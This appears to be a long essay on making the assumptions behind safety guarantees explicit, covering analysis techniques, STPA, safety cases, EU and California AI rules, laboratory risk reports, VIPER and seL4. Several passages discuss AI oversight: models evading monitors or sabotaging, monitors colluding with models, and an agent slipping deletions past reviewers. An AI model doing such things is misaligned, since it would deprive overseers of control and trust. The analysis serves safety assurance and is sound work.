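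Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed research on 12 techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and a method of comparing rival hypotheses. The key assumptions check was not among them. Coulthart also found that conflict tends to improve analysis and that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity, which is a reason to let people write their lists alone before they meet. Artner and colleagues, however, cite studies in which devil's advocacy failed to make people reexamine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. This may be because people find it easier to dismiss a colleague who has been told to disagree than one who really does.

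Many analysts told Artner and colleagues that the techniques take too long. Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency and found that a third never used them, but time pressure made no significant difference to whether analysts used them. Analysts trained in the techniques used them more.

In a paper that won a student prize from the University of Texas at Austin (2017), Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini and colleagues question whether the techniques help at all. A warning against overconfidence may make analysts underconfident, and without a measure of accuracy nobody can tell whether the correction went too far. They also argue that the techniques do nothing about inconsistency between analysts. Two teams checking a safety case for the same system could therefore return quite different lists of assumptions, each with every item marked as doubtful.

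Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, defends the techniques for a different reason: a commander who can see the assumptions behind an estimate can judge how robust it is. This helps only with the assumptions the analysts found. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose bringing the techniques closer to forecasting methods. This may produce better data, because forecasts can be scored against what happens.

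### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed, a team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster. Each person writes down reasons for the failure and then reads them aloud. The Uncertainty Project, a website about decision-making, advises teams to allow no objections at this stage. Once the team has recorded every reason, it groups them and picks risks to reduce and assumptions to test.

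A premortem suits assumptions that somebody in the room already doubts. The participants' task is to find fault, so they don't have to decide whether doing so would be rude. McDermott (2023) recalls a class in which Klein handed out the agenda and asked for comments. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but explained them away. Nobody spoke, and the silence turned out to be part of the lesson.

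Advocates of the premortem often cite Klein's figure, which Collins quotes in *The premortem*, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The study behind the figure, *Back to the Future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), supports a narrower claim. It separately varied whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. Moving the event in time made little difference, but people gave longer and more specific explanations when they treated the outcome as certain. The study compared the kinds of explanation people gave and did not test how accurately those explanations predicted real failures.

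In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem itself. According to Collins, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or its cons alone. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident, and the later recovery could mean either that they had fixed real problems or that writing down solutions is reassuring. Gandhi (2021) ran larger studies, in which 937 people predicted basketball playoffs and 708 predicted fantasy-football results, and again recorded their confidence. But a sports fan's prediction is a poor stand-in for a safety proof because it has no underlying design with hidden premises to find.

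### Examining every command

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a more systematic method called STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis). Its users don't have to suspect that anything is wrong. They need only a description of who or what controls each part of the system, and they work through it in four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
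2. Draw the control structure, showing the commands that people, organizations and machines give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each dangerous case could come about.

The fourth step often leads to a controller's false belief. Leveson (2013), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry*, describes an operator at a plant in Whiting who didn't know a carbon dioxide tank was filling. The operator had closed the intake valve, the control board showed it as closed, and the flow meter showed no flow. The high-level alarm was broken and stayed silent. The operator's belief was reasonable, but it depended on the assumption that a silent alarm meant a safe level.

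Leveson turns such assumptions into *leading indicators*, warning signs that an assumption behind a safety control is weakening. They are close to RAND's signposts. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, Leveson (2015) argues that decades of searching for industry-wide indicators, such as maintenance backlogs, have achieved little, so each system needs its own. Before the 1984 gas release at Bhopal in India, for example, the plant had turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool. Someone then raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, which removed the chance of an early warning. Either change would have been a clear indicator. An indicator also needs an owner who has to act on it. At Bhopal, an audit two years before the release had already reported many of the plant's faults, but the company hadn't made sure that anyone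 fixed them.

### A worked example: an agent and a database

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain the software around its customer database. The agent has a read-only account for the production data and another account that can change a test copy. An engineer has proved that the database refuses every delete command from the read-only account, so the company tells customers, "This AI agent cannot delete production data."

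An analyst using STPA names the loss, which is the permanent disappearance of customer records, and draws the control structure. The diagram includes the administrators who grant permissions and a deployment program that installs new code and has full rights over the database. Three of the commands in the diagram bring up assumptions that the proof doesn't mention:

| Command | How it could cause the loss | Assumption | Leading indicator |
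|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes records from the test copy | After a repair, the test copy's address points to production | The test account has no rights in production | Each night, a script uses the test account to try to delete a dummy production record |
| The agent submits new code | The deployment program runs a deletion hidden in the code | A person reads all such code carefully before it runs | The share of changes that reviewers approve in under a minute |
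| An administrator withdraws emergency permissions | After an outage, the administrator forgets to do so | The agent never keeps extra permissions after an emergency | The age of the oldest emergency permission still active |

The theorem about the read-only account stays true in all three cases. The company can test the first assumption automatically and repair a failure in minutes. The second is harder to maintain, because reviewers who have approved hundreds of harmless changes will probably start to skim.

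### Long lists and shared beliefs

All these methods can produce more assumptions than anyone can check. Dewar and colleagues say that 2,000 is clearly too many and suggest cutting the list by risk, which is roughly importance multiplied by probability. Leveson distrusts the probabilities, which can be badly wrong. The assessment of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries used a rate of one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times that rate. Dewar and colleagues are also cautious about cutting, because a planner in the 1980s could easily have struck out the disappearance of the military threat in Europe as too unlikely to consider. For a new kind of system with no failure record, it is safer to cut by consequence alone and keep anything plausible.

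A more serious objection is that a group can list many minor worries and still miss a belief that all its members share. If the Boeing staff who expected pilots to undo every MCAS movement had held a premortem, they might have listed a dozen ways for a sensor to fail and assumed in each case that the pilots would correct the problem.

Comparing two teams' lists gives an estimate of how many assumptions both teams missed, but the estimate is likely to be too low. Suppose one team finds 20 assumptions and another, working separately, finds 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the first team's list, so it probably found about half of all the assumptions. That suggests a total of about 30, of which the teams have found 25 and missed five. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. But the calculation works only if the teams miss things independently, and it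 leaves out any belief that neither team would think to doubt.

A group can examine a belief it doesn't doubt if something other than doubt prompts the questions. In STPA, an analyst has to ask what happens if the pilot's correction comes late, because the correction is a command in the diagram. Outsiders can also prompt questions. Dewar and colleagues found that identifying a plan's assumptions takes inside knowledge, but that people from outside the organization may be better at imagining what could change. A language model could be an inexpensive way to get an outside view, but it was trained on much the same textbooks the engineers studied and may repeat their conventional beliefs.

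This reply has a limit, because the people who draw the diagram can leave something out. If the analyst in the database example had forgotten the deployment program, no question would have led to it. The company can reduce this risk by drawing the diagram from records instead of memory. A log of every account that deleted a production record in the past year would include the deployment program, even if nobody remembered that it had permission.

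## Stating and auditing assumptions for regulators and users

A team that has identified its assumptions still has to report them to the people who can check them or make them true. For example, a supplier can assume that a firewall will be kept in a locked room, but only the buyer can make sure that it is. Several industries have standard formats for passing on such conditions, and AI laws have begun to require something similar.

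### Formats from security, cars and safety engineering

Vendors of security products often have them evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international standard. The vendor writes a *security target*, which lists the threats the product resists and the vendor's assumptions about its surroundings, such as that administrators are trained and not hostile. The vendor must also write *objectives for the operational environment*, which state what the buyer must ensure, and show that these objectives uphold every assumption. The product's manuals must explain how to meet the objectives.

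The evaluation laboratory checks that these documents are complete and consistent. It treats the assumptions as true without testing them, which is reasonable because it can't visit every buyer's server room. But the scheme doesn't require anyone else to visit either, so the certificate stays valid even if a buyer never reads the security target and leaves the firewall in a corridor.

A chip maker often designs a microcontroller before knowing which car will use it. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. Its maker writes down the requirements it expects the car to place on the part and the conditions it expects around it, such as a separate circuit that restarts the chip if it hangs. The standard then requires the company that builds the part into a car to confirm that each assumption holds for that car. If the car has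 no restart circuit, the company has to change the car, change the part, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

This is the obligation reading of a contract, and nobody made this check for the guidance units on Ariane 5. Of the established formats, it does the most to get assumptions discharged. It can still miss assumptions, because the integrator confirms only those the maker wrote down.

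A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims and circles for evidence. An oval marked "A" represents an assumption, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A line connects it to the claim or step that relies on it, so a reader can see where the argument lacks evidence. But the basic notation has no place to record who is responsible for an assumption or how it is checked, and an author who can't support a difficult claim can just label it an assumption.

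In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask the people writing an assurance case to search for *defeaters*, specific reasons why part of the case might be wrong, and to record what they did about each one. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that every step in the argument can also have a side claim that gives its justification or assumptions. For the cooling vessel, the step from "the sensor passed its calibration" to "the readings are accurate in service" needs the side claim that a calibrated sensor stays accurate until the next test. One defeater is that the sensor can freeze between tests.

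The team can refute a defeater, redesign the system to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the case isn't complete until the remaining defeaters have been accepted. So somebody has to decide that the plant can run with a sensor that might freeze, and a regulator can ask who decided and why.

### What AI laws require

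The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a list of assumptions. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider's technical documentation must describe the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". The provider must also formulate its assumptions about what its data measure. The instructions for use must describe foreseeable circumstances that could reduce the system's accuracy or create a risk. The company that uses the system must follow these instructions, monitor the system and warn the provider about risks.

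Suppose a hiring tool learns from managers' past ratings of their staff. The provider would have to record in its technical documentation the assumption that the ratings measure ability, and tell employers if the tool is less accurate for applicants with foreign qualifications. But the documentation is for the authorities, so an employer may see the warning about accuracy without seeing the assumption.

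None of these duties applies yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates cover the Act's main chapter on high-risk systems. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonized standards, on quality management. Providers therefore still have no agreed format for stating assumptions.

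The rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Providers of these models must also document the assumptions behind key design choices. A company that signs the voluntary code of practice for the most capable models gives the EU's AI Office a further report on each such model. The report justifies why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if one of those conditions occurs and, for its own most capable models, normally at least every six months.

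This is almost a duty to list the assumptions that a safety guarantee depends on. Its legal force is limited because, according to European Parliament Research, following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only harmonized standards can do that, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, instead requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and describe what would trigger an update. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require a separate list of assumptions, so a developer can comply with a summary that gives the conclusion but omits the assumptions behind it.

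| | State assumptions? | Justify them? | Monitor them? | Update them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes, for design choices and data | Gives reasons for design choices | Monitors the system's performance, not each assumption | Keeps the documentation current |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as conditions that would defeat the safety justification | Justifies accepting the risks | Monitors models after release | When a condition occurs, and normally every six months for the most capable models |
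| SB 53 | No separate duty | Summarizes the risk assessment | Reports serious incidents | Reviews the framework yearly |

### What laboratories write

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states its assumptions unusually explicitly. It argues that the risk of the company's models sabotaging it or its customers is very low, then lists 13 "load-bearing" claims that could plausibly stop being true, each with an example of what would undermine it. One claim reads: "Progress is gradual, with no one model release representing a dramatic improvement in capabilities." The example for this claim is a new model trained with at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one, or with a gain equivalent to five times the computing power.

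The assumption is therefore stated and has a trigger for review, and Anthropic planned a new report every three to six months. Some triggers are precise enough for an outsider to apply. For example, the claim that many forms of monitoring give visibility into a model's behavior comes into doubt if fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing in a risky setting. Others depend on judgment, such as a "dramatic increase" in a model's capability for subtle harm. The list includes no owner for any claim and no schedule for checking it.

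The list also covers only the sabotage argument. It needed replacing within two months, because the report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and by then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight numbered claims. Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the pathways to harm the company analyzed cover nearly all the risk. Stating this as a claim gives critics something definite to dispute. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary by an outside reader, finds the support for the claim unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the company tried hard to think of other pathways.

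The same commentary identifies Claim 1 as the most important. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without being noticed. Many of the later claims depend on inferring that a problem is unlikely because nobody has observed it, and that inference is weak if a model can hide what it does. These claims could all fail together, so counting them as independent support would exaggerate the strength of the case.

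Other frameworks are less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they state the assumptions their safety measures need. It gives one framework 50% on this criterion because the framework acknowledges that safety cases need many assumptions but doesn't spell them out. The paper suggests a few assumptions that a company relying on automated monitoring could state: that the model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, that the human testers are skilled enough, and that the monitor doesn't collude with the model.

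*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows what a fuller statement might look like. In its worked example, an invented company called RobotCorp uses a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as it has configured it, and lists what it relies on but does not vouch for: the underlying model, the wider network, the company's other departments, the law and the person who makes the final decision. Few safety arguments list the decision-maker as something that could fail, although the Boeing 737 MAX shows why they should.

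These documents can still describe a system at only one point in time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on AI safety cases for borrowing the name from older industries while neglecting one of a safety case's main purposes, managing hazards throughout a system's life.

### An assumption register

An *assumption register* is a maintained list that combines the useful parts of these formats. For each assumption, it records the exact statement, its kind, its owner, the evidence for it, how and how often someone checks it, what happens if it is false, and what should trigger a review. The owner should be a person or post, because "the operations department" can't answer the telephone. The cooling plant's register might include these three entries, with invented evidence:

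| Field | Air temperature | Pump delay | Heating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | The air around the sensor stays between −20 and 50 °C | The pump starts within 5 seconds of every command | The vessel never heats by more than 2 °C per second |
| Kind | Domain hypothesis | Condition on another component | Domain hypothesis inside the world model |
| Owner | Site manager | Maintenance supervisor | Process engineer |
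| Evidence | Ten years of local weather records | 300 timed starts, the slowest taking 4.1 seconds | An 800-kilowatt heater warms a 100 kg batch by 1.9 °C per second |
| Check and interval | A thermometer beside the sensor, read continuously | A timer on every command and a test start each week | A measured run at full power each month |
| Consequence if false | Readings may be wrong by any amount, so the pump may never start | The vessel can reach 100 °C if the delay is 9 seconds | The vessel can reach 100 °C if the rate is 3.6 °C per second |
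| Trigger for review | Someone moves the sensor or installs equipment near it | A start slower than 4.5 seconds, or a new pump | A new heater, liquid or recipe |

The heating limit gets into the register only if somebody reads the model and copies it out.

Each figure in the "consequence" row is valid only if the sensor is accurate to within 2 °C and the other assumptions hold. The register should therefore also give the joint condition that e + rd must stay below 20, where e is the sensor error in °C, r is the heating rate in °C per second and d is the pump delay in seconds.

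A regulator needs the whole register of assumptions, but a user mainly needs the ones they can break. In nuclear power, many assumptions of this kind are conditions of the plant's license.

### Auditing the register

An auditor should begin by specifying which version of these documents is under review, because companies revise them while others are reading them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. It reviewed each separately and published the differences. If the auditor does not specify the version, a company could answer a criticism by changing the text, and readers would not know what the criticism referred to.

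The auditor then checks the register of assumptions against the proof. This means dropping each listed assumption in turn and looking for a counterexample, then going through every condition, definition and number in the proof and asking whether it is a claim about the physical world. In the cooling plant's model, the second check finds two premises missing from the register. One is that the vessel starts cool. The other is that it stops heating once the pump runs, which is false if the coolant tank is empty. When the argument is in prose, as in Anthropic's reports, the auditor has to trace the assumptions by hand, marking which claims each conclusion relies on.

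Some assumptions are in neither the register nor the proof. The heating calculation for the cooling plant assumes a full vessel, but nobody wrote this down because everyone who did the calculation pictured a full one. The calculation uses a 100 kg batch of a liquid that behaves like water, which needs about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram to warm by 1 °C, so the 800-kilowatt heater warms the batch at 800 ÷ 420, or 1.9 °C per second. An auditor who talks to the production staff might learn that they sometimes run half batches. A half batch warms twice as fast, at 3.8 °C per second, and the peak can reach 80 + 2 + 19 = 101 °C. Any batch under about 95 kg violates the assumption about the heating rate, and any batch under about 53 kg can violate the guarantee.

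METR found such an omission in Anthropic's February report, which argued that risks from automated research were very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The evidence about full automation could all be correct without ruling this out.

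Next the auditor independently checks whether the evidence is accurate and whether it supports the exact statement. The plant's weather records describe the outside air, but the sensor sits next to a hot vessel, so the auditor should read the thermometer's log instead. The 300 timed starts are better evidence, but even if conditions never change, they show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 start in 100 is late. If the staff timed all 300 in summer, the results reveal little about starts on a cold morning.

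As part of its evidence about automation, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. None thought the model met the company's threshold. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this one. A stronger test would measure how much work researchers finish with and without the model.

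How much an auditor can test depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's August report, so they could examine its reasoning but not the data behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had extensive non-public data for its review of the same report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An auditor can therefore accept a report's conclusion while doubting a premise that is meant to give warning when the conclusion changes.

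Finally, the auditor talks to the owner of each assumption, who should be able to show the last check, say what result would worry them, and explain what they are allowed to do about it. The cooling plant's process engineer owns the heating limit, but a production planner decides the size of each batch and may never have heard of the limit. The register's trigger, "a new recipe", works only if the planner knows to call the engineer. The plant could solve this by requiring the engineer's approval for small batches or, better, by preventing the heater from running at full power when the vessel is half empty.

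This problem is harder for one of Anthropic's 13 claims, which is that no major government relies on a Claude model so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Whoever owned this claim would need to know how governments use Claude, and Anthropic says it has limited visibility into that use. The trigger is "credible evidence" of such reliance, which may reach the company late or not at all. An auditor should mark such an assumption as unmonitored, however reasonable it seems.

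### Objections to publishing assumptions

Long lists can hide the important assumptions. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, and a hurried official could miss how much of its case depends on Claim 1. The simplest remedy is to sort the register by consequence, so that the first page lists the assumptions whose failure alone would remove the guarantee. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar ranking for defeaters, based on how much each would damage the argument, how likely it is to prove correct and how much work it would take to resolve. A regulator should ignore the last criterion, which is meant to help developers plan their work.

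A simple count of resolved defeaters is a poor substitute because it doesn't reflect how serious the unresolved ones are. One existing measure of confidence is the fraction of defeaters a team has resolved, so a team could score nine out of ten with the frozen sensor still unresolved.

A long list of assumptions is still a problem even when it is well sorted. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven independent parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 50 such parts, the figure would be about 99.9%. If a register is too long to read, the design probably depends on too many assumptions. The best response is to reduce that dependence, for example by adding an independent protection such as a relief valve.

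A more serious complaint is that companies choose which assumptions to list. A company can state 13 assumptions and leave out a fourteenth because it is embarrassing or because nobody thought of it. Outsiders can reduce this risk by starting from a list the company didn't write. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) categorizes the doubts that appear in published safety cases. An auditor could use it as a checklist, although it has not yet been tested with users. For formal proofs, software can compute part of the list of assumptions. Barrett and colleagues also want outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the case. Together these measures catch many assumptions that a company would prefer not to mention, but they are less reliable for a new kind of system because older safety cases offer little guidance.

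Companies also object that disclosure can help attackers, since a list of assumptions is partly a list of ways to defeat the system. Anyone who learns that a monitor can't see a certain kind of activity can use that activity to avoid detection. But a company can usually publish an assumption without the details an attacker would need. For example, it can state publicly that its monitoring covers most internal use of the model, and give the list of unmonitored systems only to its regulator. The seL4 developers have published their assumptions for years, and users couldn't configure the kernel safely without them.

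When some material must stay secret, a company can let a few outsiders read everything and comment on the redactions. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic withheld text that could increase misuse or reveal commercial secrets, but showed it to reviewers who could comment on what was withheld. SB 53 also allows redactions for security and trade secrets if the developer describes them as far as it can and keeps the full text for five years.

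This arrangement can leave the public with little evidence to judge. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, since faster competitors could add to the risk, but it is also commercially convenient. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust. A regulator with the legal power to see the full text could check those conclusions against the evidence.

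## When a conditional guarantee is read as an unconditional one

Most people learn about a proof from an abstract, a press release or a headline, which have less room for conditions than the theorem. Even if the developers publish every assumption, a reader may conclude that the system is safe whatever happens, and may therefore buy it or leave out a backup.

### A microprocessor sold as proved correct

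In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a research laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses in which a fault could kill people. The designers kept it simple and made it stop when it detected an error. They described it at four levels of detail and planned to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above. This is how far the work got:

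| Level | What it describes | Evidence that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | What each instruction does to memory and registers | None needed, as this is the specification |
| Major-state machine | The stages of carrying out an instruction | A complete machine-checked proof |
| Block model | The main components and their connections | An unfinished machine-checked proof |
| Gate level | The logic gates that manufacturers build | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns |

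Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge, who wrote the machine-checked proofs for VIPER, explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the completed proof covers little of what matters. Both levels represent the arithmetic unit by the same expression, so the proof did not need to examine the chip's arithmetic. For the block model, Cohn worked out what each instruction does but did not finish comparing the results with the specification. Cohn also assumed there that nobody resets the chip during an instruction and that the memory always responds in time, because the specification covers neither resets nor late memory responses.

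The VIPER chip was marketed as proven correct before the proof was finished. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, describes a paper in which the designers first stated that they had used formal methods to prove the gate-level design correct, then later made clear that part of the proof was still under construction. An advertisement promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it", and *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip". According to Hansard (1988), a defence minister told Parliament in April 1988 that critical military equipment would use VIPER from the early 1990s.

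NASA commissioned an outside review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which examined each step from the specification down to the gates. Nobody had shown that the 6,000 test patterns covered every case. The arithmetic unit was too large to simulate fully, so the designers had tested it in 4-bit slices and argued informally that the slices worked together. The simulations and the proofs also used different languages, with only a hand translation between them. Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified".

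An earlier pencil-and-paper proof had passed even though the major-state description was wrong. The description had the processor check the previous instruction for legality instead of the one it had just fetched. The chips didn't have this fault, probably because, as Cohn suggests, the manufacturers worked from different documents. If so, even a correct proof would have been weak evidence about the chips.

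Charter Technologies, a small English firm that had licensed VIPER technology, sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. VIPER's first commercial user, an Australian maker of railway signals, had threatened similar action the year before, according to *User Threatens Court Action Over MoD Chip* (1990). Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no court decided what counts as a mathematical proof. Nobody had found a design fault in the chips. MacKenzie attributes VIPER's poor sales partly to its low speed and customers' reluctance to abandon familiar processors, so the disputed claim may not have caused most of Charter's losses.

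The advertisements wrongly presented unfinished steps as finished, which a reviewer could discover by reading the proofs. They also left out conditions that would have applied even to a complete proof, such as the assumption that the manufactured chip matches its design. John Kershaw, who led the project, conceded this second point in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, writing that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a proof of any physical device.

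### seL4 and the word "unhackable"

The seL4 kernel's proofs were complete and its developers published their assumptions, but people still overstated the result. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot searched Google for pages that mention seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "zero bugs", and Google reported more than 8,300. The second Google result for "seL4 proofs" was a page by the project explaining why the proofs do not guarantee that seL4 is unhackable or has zero bugs.

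The count is a rough measure of the misunderstanding, because the search would also match a page that says "seL4 is not unhackable". Murray and van Oorschot don't report how many pages made the claim and how many denied it.

Experts' wording can add to the confusion. One seL4 paper says its strong theorem provides "guarantees" but also calls the result "not an iron-clad" statement about security. Both are accurate, but a reader has to know that the guarantees apply to a model. A 2017 workshop report says that formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". Every condition that could make the claim false is in the parenthesis, which a journalist could easily cut.

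Murray and van Oorschot compare such conditions to the fine print of an insurance policy. Even specialists need time to read them properly. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

### The dispute over program proof

Computer scientists were arguing about what such proofs mean before VIPER existed. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, described how mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, restate it, generalize it and use it, finding errors along the way. De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would do this for a program's proof, which would be thousands of lines long and very dull, so people could only believe it blindly or not at all.

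They also described what blind belief in verification might lead to. A programmer who receives the message "VERIFIED" doesn't learn the limits within which the program works, or what happens outside them. Designers who are sure that a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails badly. For example, the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program.

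Part of this argument is out of date. De Millo and colleagues predicted that no real system would ever receive the message "VERIFIED", but seL4 has since done so. A small proof checker can also check the proofs that they thought people would have to read. The warning about safeguards still applies, because it depends only on what designers believe. The paper remains divisive. Leslie Lamport, commenting on his own 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, says the paper made excellent observations but thinks it drew the wrong conclusions because it treated the most naive advocates of verification as typical, though he adds that there were, unfortunately, quite a few of them. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that the title's accusation came from a colleague of an editor who was about to reprint the paper.

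In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection, that no proof can guarantee what a computer will do. He reasoned that people can prove facts about an algorithm conclusively because it is an abstract object, but can learn how a running program behaves only from experience because it is a physical process.

Ten researchers, including Nancy Leveson, who later developed the STPA method, responded angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that anyone in the field claimed such a guarantee. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had claimed it. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise quotes Hoare as writing that people can in principle deduce "all the consequences of executing"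 a program from its text. So Fetzer was criticizing a view that a leading expert had published.

Barwise calls the underlying mistake the Fallacy of Identification, which means treating a mathematical model as the thing it represents. This is natural while working on a proof, but someone has to check afterward how well the model fits the real system. Barwise didn't share Fetzer's pessimism, because all applied mathematics has a gap between model and reality, and models of computers are better than most. Other critics of Fetzer thought the gap between hardware and its model was too small to matter. That is reasonable for ordinary arithmetic, but Spectre and Rowhammer later showed that it is wrong for security.

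### What advocates of provably safe AI claim

A similar dispute has begun over AI. *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, published by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in 2023, proposes that powerful AI systems supply a proof with each solution. A simple "gatekeeper" program would check the proof before the solution could affect the world. Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 proposal for guaranteed-safe AI is more guarded, since its guarantee holds only relative to a world model and may be a limit on the probability of harm.

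*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) adds that the approach doesn't promise "100% safety" or try to give an AI system good goals. The approach aims to contain systems that are too dangerous to use directly but not yet able to discover new physics. It works best in fields scientists already understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and is unsuitable for chatbots.

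The name "guaranteed safe" omits the assumptions that the guarantee depends on. In the comments on Ammann's post, one researcher who works on the approach called the name a misnomer because the approach provides only some of several imperfect layers of protection.

### The objections and how well they are answered

Ammann replies mainly to two critics. Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann quotes at length, argues in steps:

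- A proof applies to a model, and any model of the physical world is greatly simplified.
- Turning the model into a guarantee requires detailed data about the world's starting state.
- The worst threats from AI are too complex to model.
- AI can help to write proofs, but modeling and specification are harder, and an AI system able to do those may arrive too late.
- Nobody can easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof.

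The other critic, Hatfield-Dodds, maintains a popular software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but thinks advocates claim too much for it. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) argues that AI models are far too large to verify, that a world model only moves the problem elsewhere, and that verified software can't replace machine learning.

The objection about size is correct, but it doesn't apply to Ammann and Omohundro's proposal. They agree that nobody can verify the inner workings of a large language model, so they propose to check what it produces.

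Ammann's best reply, on simplified models and starting data, is that a model can be inexact and still be true. For example, a model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. Such a model *over-approximates* the world: it allows everything that can really happen and probably more. The cooling vessel's model does this by assuming an upper limit on the heating rate instead of predicting the rate. This answers the demand for detailed data, but the limit can still be too low, as it was for half batches.

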